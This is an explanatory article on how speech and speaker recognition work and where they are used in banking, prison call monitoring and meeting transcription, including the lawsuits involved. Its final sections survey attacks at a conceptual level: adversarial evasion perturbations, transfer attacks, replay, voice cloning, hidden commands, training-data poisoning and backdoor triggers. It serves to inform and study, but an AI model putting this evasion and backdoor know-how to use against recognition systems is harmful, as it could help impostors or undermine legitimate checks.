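# Voice recognition in use, and evasion attacks on speaker and speech systems

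## How machines recognise words and speakers

Voice recognition is a loose name for two technologies. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text, as in dictation programs and automatic captions. Speaker recognition identifies whose voice is in a recording, and banks that check callers by voice use it. Police forces, prisons, meeting software and phone surveillance use one or often both. Since about 2015 researchers have shown that small changes to a recording can make either technology fail, which raises the question of whether such changes could protect speakers who do not want to be recognised.

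"Voice recognition" can mean transcribing speech or identifying the speaker, and a program can do either without the other. A speaker who hides their voice therefore doesn't hide their words, which may still identify them through a name, an address or a mention of a particular meeting.

Speaker recognition includes two tasks, verification and identification. In speaker verification, a person claims an identity, and the system accepts or rejects the claim by checking their voice against that identity. In speaker identification, the system searches many stored voices for the best match to a voice, without a claimed identity. Both tasks require enrolment, which means storing reference recordings of known people. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) separates closed-set identification, where the system has to pick one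 of the enrolled people, from open-set identification, where it can also return "unknown". The difference matters for evasion because an enrolled speaker who avoids the correct match in a closed-set system is identified as somebody else.

Diarisation works out who spoke when by cutting a recording into stretches and grouping those that seem to come from the same voice. It needs no enrolment, and it produces labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" rather than names. Working systems often combine diarisation with identification or verification. *Target Speaker Identification* (2026) describes a live pipeline that diarises first and then verifies each stretch against one enrolled person. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) puts identification and verification after diarisation to tag speakers in meetings. In its scoring, a stretch from an enrolled person counts as correct only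 if the system accepts it and attaches the right name, and a stretch from anyone else counts as a false alarm if the system accepts it under any name.

### One second of audio

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and the computer measures that voltage at regular intervals. Most speech software uses 16,000 measurements, called samples, for each second of sound. Each sample is usually a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, which the software divides by 32,768 to get a value between −1 and 1. Telephone audio often has half as many samples. The US standards institute, NIST, has run public tests of speaker recognition since 1996. It supplied phone calls at 8,000 samples a second and sound from videos at 16,000 (NIST, 2024). A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so those phone calls contain nothing above 4,000 hertz.

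Individual samples reveal little. Vowels and voices differ in their mixture of frequencies, which changes many times a second. The software therefore cuts the audio into short frames, typically 25 milliseconds long (400 samples), and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), so one second holds 98 complete frames. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the frames overlap because the software fades each one towards zero at its edges to avoid artefacts, and without overlap the faded parts would contribute almost nothing.

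A Fourier transform then measures how strong each frequency is within a frame. With 400 samples it gives readings 40 hertz apart, from 0 up to 8,000. Most systems keep only the strengths and throw away the phase, which records how the waves line up in time. Next comes a step modelled on human hearing, which separates low pitches finely and high pitches coarsely. The mel scale converts a frequency f in hertz as follows:

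mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

On the mel scale, the bottom 1,000 hertz of the recording take up 1,000 mel, while the top 1,000 hertz, from 7,000 to 8,000, take up only about 138. A bank of overlapping triangular filters, spaced along this scale, adds up the energy in each band, and the software takes the logarithm of each total. With 80 filters, the second of speech becomes a grid of 98 by 80 numbers, called the log-mel spectrogram. People often describe it as a picture of sound, though McLoughlin and colleagues warn against taking that too literally. Moving a pattern up the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound, whereas an object in a photograph stays the same object wherever it appears.

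Up to the spectrogram, a transcription program and a speaker-recognition program may do nearly the same arithmetic. Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, and ECAPA-TDNN, a 2020 speaker-recognition design that researchers still build on, both use the 25-millisecond window and 10-millisecond step. Each then passes the resulting numbers to a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable values set by training on examples.

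### From the spectrogram to text

Whisper's network has two halves. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio that they had collected from the internet together with its transcripts. The encoder reads the spectrogram and produces a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the rule for the i-th token:

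pᵢ = P(yᵢ | earlier tokens, h, c)

Here h is the encoder's output and c is a short set of instructions, such as which language to expect and whether to transcribe or translate. For each position, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks from the most likely ones.

The transcript thus depends partly on the sound and partly on which words usually follow which. Radford and colleagues found, for example, that early versions of Whisper inserted plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many internet transcripts include speaker names, so the model had been trained to predict them. Brief extra training on transcripts without names removed this behaviour.

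Researchers measure the accuracy of transcripts by word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a caller says the nine words "please send the money to my brother on Friday" and the software writes "please send money to my other brother on Sunday". It has dropped "the", added "other" and replaced "Friday" with "Sunday", so the WER is three divided by nine, or 33%. Because added words count as errors, WER can exceed 100%.

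Word error rate (WER) counts every word error equally, so a missing "the" matters as much as a wrong day. It also counts harmless differences in format as errors, such as "10" for "ten". Radford and colleagues therefore standardise the text before counting, which alone cut the measured rate by up to half on several datasets. They warn that their rules may favour Whisper's transcription style. A WER is also hard to interpret without knowing which recordings were used. By 2021 the best system had a WER of 1.4% on LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read speech on which an earlier study had measured human transcribers at 5.8%. But on other recordings, systems trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person.

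### From the spectrogram to a speaker

A speaker-recognition network has to produce something of fixed size from a recording of any length. ECAPA-TDNN computes many quantities, called channels, for each frame and then summarises each channel over time. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, use a weighted average:

μ(c) = Σ α(t,c) × h(t,c), summed over all frames t

In this formula, h(t,c) is the value of channel c at frame t, and the weights α(t,c) add up to one across the frames. The model also computes a weighted standard deviation. Since every channel has its own weights, one channel can draw mostly on vowels and another mostly on consonants. A final layer reduces these statistics to 192 numbers, called the speaker embedding. Two recordings of the same person should give embeddings that are close together.

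Desplanques and colleagues trained a network to sort recordings among 5,994 speakers, most of them in noisy online videos, without giving it a definition of a voice. *ECAPA-TDNN Embeddings for Speaker Diarization* (2021) describes how engineers then discard the network's final output and keep the values from the layer before it, which also work for people who were not in the training data.

Training also teaches the network what to ignore. Desplanques and colleagues added copies of each recording with background babble, echo, changed tempo and audio compression. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, went much further, training on 63,934 speakers from seven collections and simulating the damage done by a dozen audio formats, including telephone codecs. Calling from somewhere noisy or over a poor line, the simplest idea for evasion, is therefore less likely to work.

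To compare two embeddings a and b, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. With embeddings of three numbers instead of 192, the products for (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) add up to 8 and both lengths are 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1), the products add up to 0, so the cosine is 0. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) still uses a 192-number embedding and this comparison.

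### Thresholds and the equal error rate

To act on a score such as 0.41, the operator needs a threshold, and the system accepts the match when the score reaches it. *The TCG CREST -- RKMVERI Submission* (2025), which describes a system built for an Indian government challenge, reports that genuine and impostor scores formed two groups, with few scores between 0.25 and 0.35. The team fitted a bell curve to each group to choose the dividing point. The system still misidentified 8.34% of the enrolled person's speaking time. Thresholds do not carry over between systems, because another network's scores would divide at a different point.

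In a hypothetical test, an operator scores ten pairs of recordings in which both come from the same person (genuine pairs) and ten in which they come from different people (impostor pairs).

Genuine scores: 0.82, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.46, 0.38, 0.27

Impostor scores: 0.49, 0.41, 0.33, 0.26, 0.21, 0.16, 0.11, 0.07, 0.02, −0.05

| Threshold | False acceptances (impostor pairs) | False rejections (genuine pairs) |
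|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because the highest impostor score, 0.49, is above three of the genuine scores. At a threshold of 0.40, both error rates are 20%, which is the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better for the operator, and an EER of 50% is no better than guessing.

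The threshold also affects how hard it is for an evader, a speaker who alters audio to escape recognition, to succeed. If an evader's recordings normally score 0.61, the alterations must lower the score by more than 0.11 to get below a threshold of 0.50, but by more than 0.41 to get below a threshold of 0.20.

Few operators have reason to sit exactly at the EER. NIST scores systems by a weighted cost instead. In one of its settings, one comparison in a hundred is genuine and the two kinds of error cost the same, which makes the formula

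cost = false-rejection rate + 99 × false-acceptance rate

on a scale where rejecting everybody costs 1. In the invented test, the threshold of 0.50 costs 0.30. The EER threshold of 0.40 costs 20, twenty times worse than a machine that turns everyone away. An investigator who would rather listen to fifty wrong recordings than miss the right one would weigh the errors the other way and push the threshold down, and would be harder to evade.

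Researchers still report the equal error rate (EER) because it needs no assumption about how serious each kind of error is. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 contest in recognising speakers across languages, ranks entries by EER and uses the weighted cost to break ties. The EER can mislead when someone has tampered with the audio, because it is computed at a new threshold, where the error rates on the altered recordings are equal. An operator unaware of the tampering would still be using the old threshold, so the false-rejection rate there is closer to how often the evader goes unrecognised. *Enkidu* (2025), which is about protecting voices from cloning, sets its threshold where the two error rates are nearest to equal on a list of test pairs. That is sensible for an experiment, but a bank or police force may use a quite different threshold.

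Error rates on the standard benchmark, VoxCeleb1, have fallen steeply. The benchmark holds over 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities, according to *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026). On its original list of test pairs, two generations of systems from before neural networks had equal error rates of 15.0% and 8.8%, according to *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* (2025). ECAPA-TDNN reached 0.87% in 2020. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) describes a system that had reached 0.12% by October 2025.

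That last system had an EER of 4.67% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese web speech in many genres, nearly forty times its VoxCeleb figure. Borodin and colleagues' own model went from 0.35% on clean recordings to 1.99% when they pooled 26 kinds of simulated damage, and they caution that a VoxCeleb EER below 1% does not prove robustness outside the laboratory. Recording length probably matters as well. A model with a published EER of 0.29% on full recordings scored 1.6% when they gave it four-second clips, though other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. Conversation is harder still, and on 23 episodes of a radio programme, *Target Speaker Identification* found the best trade-off near a 5% false-acceptance rate, where the system caught only about 60% of the target's speech. Some of those misses may come from diarisation rather than from the embeddings, but a speaker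 may still sometimes go unrecognised without trying to.

In identification, the number of false matches grows with the number of stored voices. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false acceptance, one search against 10,000 voices yields about ten false matches. Borodin and colleagues also describe "universal" embeddings, which come from a few recordings that rank near the top of many unrelated searches. On a large YouTube collection, their best model filled 74% of the top places with the right speaker, or 77% after they re-ordered the results by how similar the candidates were to one another. A good EER is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy in a search than in a yes-or-no check.

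### Adversarial examples

All of these errors happen by accident. A person can also cause them on purpose, with a change so slight that a listener barely notices it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to the vocabulary of the field, define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a finished system misclassify or misbehave. Making one in order to get a wrong answer is an evasion attack. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, put it in symbols:

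x′ = x + δ, with f(x′) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ < ε

The original recording is x, the system is f and the correct answer is y. The added sound δ is the adversarial perturbation, and ε limits its size. If ε is 0.002 and applies to every sample on a scale from −1 to 1, no sample may move by more than about 65 of the 32,768 steps between silence and maximum. Ordinary noise that faint would seldom change the answer. The perturbation does because someone has computed it to alter the spectrogram in a way that pushes the embedding, or the next token, in a chosen direction. In the invented test, it would lower the speaker's score from 0.61 to below the threshold, while friends would still recognise the voice.

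The cap ε only approximates what people can hear. A quiet change can be audible as hiss in a pause, and a loud vowel can mask a larger one, so Lan and colleagues treat listening tests as the most direct measure of whether people notice a perturbation.

How much the attacker knows matters a great deal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the system's design and trained values. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption but justify studying it as a test of the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can usually submit recordings, see the resulting score or at least the decision, and adjust the next attempt. Someone talking on a monitored phone line does not get even this feedback.

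Such a caller has to rely on transfer, meaning that an attack computed for one system also works against another. The evader builds or downloads a substitute, attacks it as a white box and hopes that the altered audio also fools the real system. Attacks sometimes transfer, and one explanation that Vassilev and colleagues relay is that networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between their answers. Lan and colleagues sort the obstacles to transfer into differences in how the substitute and the target extract features from the sound, in the recordings that trained them, and in the design of their networks. An evader facing an unknown system may run into all three at once.

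## Where voice recognition is used, and what its errors do

A false match attaches a voice to the wrong person, and a missed match fails to connect a voice with its owner. Who suffers from either error depends on what the operator uses the system for. A bank customer who phones to move money wants the software to recognise their voice, while a prisoner who dials with a cellmate's code wants to avoid recognition. Someone who joins a video meeting may not know that software is analysing voices.

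### Callers who want a match

Telephone banking services and other call centres use voice recognition for speaker verification. Amazon launched one such system, Connect Voice ID, in 2021. Its manual, AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, describes the procedure. On a customer's first call, an agent confirms their identity by ordinary means, such as a mother's maiden name or a code sent by text message. The software then collects 30 seconds of the customer's speech from the conversation, excluding silence, and computes a voiceprint, the industry's term for a stored speaker embedding or something like it. On later calls, it needs 10 seconds of speech by default, which the customer can supply by answering a few routine questions. It then compares the new voiceprint with the stored one.

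In banking, a false match lets an impostor into the account, and the customer or the bank bears the loss. After a missed match, the customer usually has to spend a few minutes answering security questions. Some customers can't enrol at all. In November 2025 a customer of Halifax, a British bank, asked to register his voice, and staff told him he was not eligible without saying why. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British banks and their customers, rejected his complaint, accepting that voice recognition doesn't work for every customer and that a bank may reasonably decline to discuss its security systems.

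Connect Voice ID could also check callers against a watchlist of known fraudsters. A company could add recordings of the fraudsters, who hadn't agreed to enrol, and the software scored how closely a caller's voice resembled theirs. An honest customer who sounded like one of them might have faced extra questions without learning why.

Amazon stopped taking new customers for the product in May 2025 and ended support on 20 May 2026. It recommended that clients move to Pindrop, a specialist firm that also verifies callers by voice, so its exit is little evidence against the technique. Simon Marchand, a consultant on fraud and biometrics, attributed the exit to Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). On 12 August 2026, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced voice authentication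 for that call-centre product, with general release on 15 September. Callers can enrol and verify themselves while talking to a person or an AI agent, and the company running the call centre can add one-time passcodes and personal questions.

Voice cloning has made those extra checks more important, though figures for the damage are poor. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), who both work for a fraud-detection company, report in *The voice fraud threat to banking* that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions grew about twentyfold in 2024 and that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025. They give no source for either number. In their leading example, the fake voice of a chief financial officer deceived a finance worker, not a verification system, and the worker transferred $25 million. They also report that 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers, but this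 may be due more to nuisance calls than to doubts about voice checks. More usefully, they report that banks are looking at ways to combine the voice with the caller's behaviour and the details of the transaction, partly because tools that detect synthetic speech are less accurate on ordinary phone lines.

Voice assistants can also enrol their users. Amazon's Alexa has its own Voice ID, which users set up on the device. In a household, the software only has to choose among a few voices, and a false match would probably do no worse than bring up someone else's settings. Even so, Alexa users in Illinois sued Amazon, alleging that it had unlawfully collected their voice data. Amazon replied that users had consented during set-up. A federal judge let the case continue but called the question a "close call", according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users' BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*.

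Dictation needs no enrolment because the software only has to recognise words. The speaker can see its mistakes on screen and correct them, which people cannot do when someone else transcribes their phone calls.

### Prison calls

US prisons generally attribute a call to the owner of the personal identification number (PIN) that the caller enters. Some prisoners use one another's PINs because debts are repaid in phone minutes, according to The Appeal's *Prison Tech Company Is Questioned for Retaining 'Voice Prints'*, a 2019 report that drew largely on a jail in Fort Bend County, Texas. Others use someone else's PIN to contact a victim or a witness. Securus Technologies, a prison phone company, sells software called Investigator Pro to detect such calls. It flags calls in which the voice doesn't match the PIN's owner (verification) and scores how well that voice matches other prisoners' voices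 (identification).

Prisoners have little say in whether their voices are enrolled. At Sing Sing prison in New York, John Dukes had to repeat phrases to an automated voice or lose his phone access, and he told The Intercept that nobody explained what the recording was for. Texas makes enrolment a condition of using its state prison phones. In Pinal County, Arizona, prisoners who refuse may call only their lawyers. Securus's 2019 contract with Alachua County, Florida, provides for "a covert voice print enrollment process". The Intercept counted at least 200,000 enrolled prisoners across the country. New York alone had enrolled roughly 46,000, about 92% of its prisoners.

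Many people whose voiceprints jails store have not been convicted of anything. Fort Bend takes a voiceprint from everyone it detains, and most of them are awaiting trial. The voiceprint stays in the system after release unless Securus or the sheriff receives an order to delete it. The state prison systems of New York and Texas also keep former prisoners' voiceprints, which lets them identify released people whom current prisoners call.

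In 2019 William Pailes, a sergeant in the Fort Bend sheriff's office, went through one day's flagged calls for The Appeal. Investigator Pro had matched the voices to other detainees with scores of 83%, 79%, 55% and 45%. If those scores were true probabilities, the expected number of wrong matches among the four would be

0.17 + 0.21 + 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.38

If the errors were independent, the chance that all four matches were right would be about 16%. The last match would more likely be wrong than right. Reading the scores as probabilities may still overstate the software's accuracy, because a score can be treated as a probability only after someone has checked it against calls with known speakers. A Securus executive declined to answer questions about how the product works.

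The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* states that the sergeant then sent the recordings to prosecutors. The Appeal, which spoke to him, reported only that his office was considering whether to send such calls. There is firmer evidence of use in a prosecution from Gainesville, Florida, where the sheriff's office accused Roosevelt Smoaks of calling his girlfriend, his mother and a bail bondsman on other inmates' PINs. *Firm Takes Steps To Keep Secretive Voice-Print Technology Used On Florida Inmates*, from the Florida public broadcaster WUFT, quotes the court filing, in which an investigator wrote that Investigator Pro had reported a "high probability" that the caller was Smoaks. The investigator added that he had separately recognised the voice. This is stronger evidence than a score alone, but a listener who already has a name from the software isn't a fully independent check.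 WUFT found at least two more cases in the same county in which the software supported criminal charges.

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common PIN abuse is as well as on the software. Securus's estimates for New York implied more than 20 million calls a year. Suppose that prisoners made 2% of 20 million calls on someone else's PIN, and that the software caught 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of honest calls. It would flag 360,000 real cases and 196,000 honest calls, so about 35% of its flags would be wrong. If prisoners made only 0.2% of calls on someone else's PIN, software with the same error rates would flag 36,000 real cases and 199,600 honest calls, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

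A false match can do a prisoner serious harm. A voice match could affect discipline, housing or a referral for criminal investigation, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*. A missed match can also hurt people. A witness may go on receiving threats, and the owner of a stolen PIN may be blamed for them.

LEO Technologies, a Texas company, entered this market on 27 July 2026 with Verus Voice AI. According to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), the company presented it as a tool against PIN abuse and promised that qualified staff would review each finding before anyone acted. A company executive said that the software "continuously builds and monitors identities across every call", which suggests that it can enrol people without a separate recording session.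 On its website, the company goes further and offers to identify speakers "even when they don't want to be identified". It also lists searches with an uploaded voice sample and identification across agencies. In a press release four days after the launch, LEO Technologies (2026) added that the product uses voice to gauge "intensity, distress, and imminence".

All of this is the vendor's own description. LEO's website advertises more than a billion processed calls but gives no error rate for recognising speakers. The Fort Bend scores don't indicate its accuracy, because they came from a rival's product seven years earlier. The Next Web noted that LEO has not disclosed whether it keeps the voices of people outside the prison, or how long it keeps any voice. The company's largest reported contract, a five-year, $106 million deal with the Federal Bureau of Prisons, was reported in May 2026. Correctional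 News describes that work as transcription, translation, search and analysis of prisoners' communications, so the contract doesn't show how widely prisons use LEO's speaker recognition.

LEO transcribes calls with Amazon's speech recogniser, then uses AI to search the text for threats and coded language. A transcription error could send an investigator after an innocent caller or hide a prisoner's talk of suicide, and the people on the call never see the transcript.

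### Searches through large collections

Prisons can also search monitored calls for the voices of people outside, such as prisoners' relatives and friends, who have not enrolled in the system. New York's prison department confirmed to The Intercept that investigators can extract a voiceprint from an outside caller and use it to find other calls with the same voice. It said that the program does not attach names to these voiceprints. Pinal County uses the same capability to detect when several prisoners talk to the same outsider.

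The number of false matches grows with the size of such a collection. At a false match rate of 1%, a single search of a million stored voices gives about 10,000 false matches. If the right person is among the million and the search has a 90% chance of finding them, a name picked at random from the results has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being right. Reducing the expected number of false matches to one would require a false match rate of one in a million, and the stricter threshold would miss the right person more often.

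Small collections run into the same trouble when many people pass through the system. With N stored voices and a probability p that any one wrong voice passes the threshold, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a bank compared each caller with a hypothetical watchlist of 500 fraudsters at a false match rate of 0.1%, about 39% of honest callers would sound enough like someone on the list to set off an alert. This figure assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true. Some callers sound like many fraudsters and others like none, so the alerts would probably affect fewer callers, but each of them more often.

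Investigators can shorten the list of matches by searching only the 500 people in one building, where a 1% false-match rate produces about five false matches, or by using dates and phone numbers to rule people out. Many systems can also return only the ten best matches, but they return ten whether or not the person sought is in the collection. The strangers on that list are the ones who sound most like the target. Human review, which LEO offers as its safeguard, is therefore likely to be weakest after a large search, because the reviewer has to tell apart the most similar voices the software could find.

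New York archives more than 20 million prison calls a year. Searching a year's calls for one outside caller would return about 200,000 wrong calls at a 1% false match rate, and still about 200 at a rate of one in 100,000. A woman who speaks only to her imprisoned son might then appear to be in regular contact with several prisoners. Bianca Tylek, who campaigned against commercial interests in criminal justice, feared that prisons would use such searches to trace outside organisers and punish the prisoners they support. She cited retaliation during a 2018 prison strike, but had no example of staff using voice searches for it.

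Intelligence agencies have done the opposite, searching many recordings for a few known voices. The Intercept reported in 2019 that US agencies had used speaker recognition more than a decade earlier to identify al-Qaeda leaders in audio the group posted online. That was probably one of the easier uses, since analysts had a short list of likely speakers. A $50 million Defense Department grant also helped pay for the technology behind Investigator Pro. Securus wrote in its 2017 proposal to New York that the department needed to find terrorists' calls among the millions made to and from the United States each day. Comparing one stored voice with a million calls a day at a 1% false match rate gives the same 10,000 false matches, but every day. Each puts an innocent caller under suspicion, probably without their knowledge. A missed match may let an attack go ahead, so agencies have a strong reason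 to accept false matches.

It is less clear whether US police search prison voiceprints. Jerome Greco, a digital forensics lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, warned that police could compare them with voices on a wiretap, even though scientists doubt that such matches are reliable enough for prosecutions. New York's prison department declined to tell The Intercept whether it would share the data. LEO now advertises "Cross-Agency Voice Identification", though such sharing is not yet known to happen. A 2013 patent from Global Tel Link, another prison phone company, described a national database of the voices of everyone with a telephone account, but the patent is not evidence that the database was built. In one example, police would use it to recognise a wanted person ordering a pizza and then get the address from the pizzeria.

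### Meetings and the Illinois privacy law

Meeting assistants record a video call, transcribe it and label who said what, which is diarisation plus names. Nobody deliberately enrols, and most participants don't choose the software. Its errors are mostly misattributions. A false match puts one person's remark under another's name, which matters little in a weekly catch-up but a lot in some of the settings that Workplace Privacy Report lists, such as witness interviews and meetings with patients. A missed match may only leave a remark labelled "speaker 2". The lawsuits over these tools concern whether the software creates voiceprints of people who never agreed to it, which would be wrong even if every label were correct.

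The plaintiffs rely on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. The law requires private companies that collect biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, to give written notice, obtain a written release and publish a deletion policy. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. For a class of 10,000 people with one violation each, damages would total between $10 million and $50 million.

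On 18 November 2025, Katelin Cruz joined an online meeting of the organisation Western Illinois Dreamers, where another participant had switched on Fireflies, an AI meeting assistant. Cruz had no Fireflies account and had signed nothing. A month later, her lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Werman and Frawley, 2025) alleged that Fireflies had captured her voiceprint, on the grounds that the company markets a feature for recognising different speakers, which "necessarily" involves a template of each voice. The feature may not need one, because a meeting platform tracks which account is sending sound, and an assistant could in principle take its speaker labels from there. It has to tell people apart by voice only when several of them share a microphone.

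Workplace Privacy Report wrote in April 2026 that whether Fireflies collects biometric data "remains to be seen". By then Ethan Fricker had filed a second suit against the company in Illinois, according to Top Class Actions (2026). The Cruz case is before Judge Sue Myerscough in the federal court for central Illinois, and Law360's *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025) listed no ruling as of May 2026.

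The case against Otter, a rival assistant, has gone further. On 13 August 2026 a federal court in California allowed the BIPA claims to proceed, along with claims under federal and Californian eavesdropping laws. The judge found it plausible that Otter's speaker-tagging features capture voiceprints when the company builds speaker profiles (Braswell, 2026, *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*). Otter had argued that its software was an invited participant in the meeting and could therefore record it. The court disagreed because, on the plaintiffs' account, Otter keeps the recordings and trains its own models on them (National Law Review, *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*). At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, and nobody has yet proved that Otter stores voiceprints.

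Five Illinois residents are suing Microsoft in Seattle over Teams, which has offered live transcription with speaker names since 2021. They claim that its diarisation works by creating voiceprints (Legal Newsline, *Microsoft hit with IL biometric class action over Teams call transcriptions*). Microsoft answered in May 2026 that its "routine transcription functions" don't produce voiceprints because the data doesn't identify anyone personally (Adlin, 2026, *Microsoft Says Teams Info Not 'Voiceprint' Under BIPA*). In July it asked the judge to send several plaintiffs to individual arbitration or dismiss the revised complaint. The judge has refused to compel arbitration or pause the case, but left both sides free to raise the question again (Hanson, 1 December 2026, *Microsoft Can't Compel Arbitration In 'Voiceprint' Suit For Now*).

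Microsoft's argument has some technical basis, because diarisation alone doesn't name the speakers. But the software often relies on speaker embeddings, which could identify a person if someone compared them with a named recording. The legal question is whether that possibility is enough to defeat the argument.

A federal judge in California has held that Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, can cover voice recordings that a company could use to identify a speaker, even if it never has. Natalie Delgado sued Meta in 2023 over voice recordings she had sent through Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case, writing that "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado's expert had testified that Meta has speaker-recognition technology and stores recordings in systems that link to user accounts.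 In one test, the expert took ten voice messages from Delgado's account, found the voice that occurred most often and tied it to the account's owner. Meta objected that people also upload other people's voices, according to Biometric Update's *Meta loses bid to end BIPA voiceprint suit as case moves forward*. The judge left that dispute for trial.

She also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, and declined to say exactly when a recording becomes one, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. A hearing on whether Delgado can represent a class of Illinois users is due on 18 December 2026. For the "if it could" test, Illston relied on a 2024 face recognition ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Seattle. The judge in the Microsoft case must also follow that ruling, but the judge in the Fireflies case, in Illinois, does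 not have to.

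## Evasion, impersonation and other ways to make voice recognition fail

People who try to make voice recognition fail differ in what they alter, when they alter it and what result they need. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning (2025) separates the training stage, when a system learns from examples, from the deployment stage, when it processes new recordings. Enrolment usually falls between the two.

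| Attack | What the person alters | When | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Their own speech, or a recording of it | Deployment | The system fails to recognise the speaker, or gets the words wrong |
| Impersonation | The audio they submit | Deployment | The system accepts them as a particular enrolled person |
| Replay | Nothing in the voice: they play a recording of the enrolled person | Deployment | Same as impersonation |
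| Voice cloning | They generate new speech in the enrolled person's voice | Deployment | Same as impersonation |
| Hidden command | A sound that a device hears as words and people don't | Deployment | The device obeys |
| Poisoning | Recordings for training or enrolment | Before deployment | The finished system makes the errors they want |
| Backdoor | Training recordings, and later an input with a trigger in it | Both stages | The system works normally until it meets the trigger |

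Replay and cloning are methods of impersonation. NIST uses "evasion" more broadly, for any altered input that makes a finished system give a wrong result, so its term includes impersonation. The narrower meaning in the table suits voice recognition better, because avoiding a match and getting one can be very different tasks.

Hidden commands are attacks on speech recognition. Lan and colleagues distinguish hidden commands that use sounds people take for noise, ordinary recordings with changes too faint to notice, and sounds people can't hear, such as those above 20,000 hertz. For a hidden command to work, the device has to recognize particular words, such as an instruction to unlock a door. Spoiling a transcript is easier, since any wrong words will do.

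Poisoning requires access that a caller rarely has. In one experiment described by Kamel and colleagues, attackers mislabelled 10% of the training recordings and put their own voices into half of the victim's enrolment recordings. Up to 90% of their attempts then succeeded. Kamel and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because it required access to the training process and assumed ten enrolment recordings per person, while real systems usually take one to three. A backdoor attack can require altering less data. Another team converted some training speech into a different voice and used that voice as the trigger. Altering 1% of the data gave a success rate of 99.94%, though this fell sharply when the voices in training and in use didn't match. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024), a survey, covers both speech and speaker recognition and lists telephone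 surveillance as one use of these systems. However, a person on a monitored line has no control over the operator's training data, so they can only change the sound of the call.

### Who the attacker is

In papers about attacks on speaker recognition, the attacker is the person who alters the audio. In papers about voice anonymisation, which replaces a speaker's voice while keeping the words, the attacker is usually the person trying to identify the speaker. A 90% attack success rate is therefore good for the speaker in the first kind of paper and bad in the second.

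Turner's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Security and Privacy in Speaker Recognition Systems*, contains both meanings. Turner first develops an attack that lets an adversary impersonate a chosen user. He then turns to protecting speakers and warns of "linkage attacks" that use exposed voice data against individuals. NIST's "privacy attacks" differ from both, as they extract information about a system's training data or the system itself.

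*AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists the reasons someone might want to fool speaker recognition. A wanted person may want to evade detection, or someone may want to use an illegal service anonymously, and the paper marks both purposes as malicious. It marks protection against excessive surveillance as "beneficial", but still calls the person seeking it an "adversary". In all three cases, the technical problem is to stop the system from recognising an enrolled speaker as themselves.

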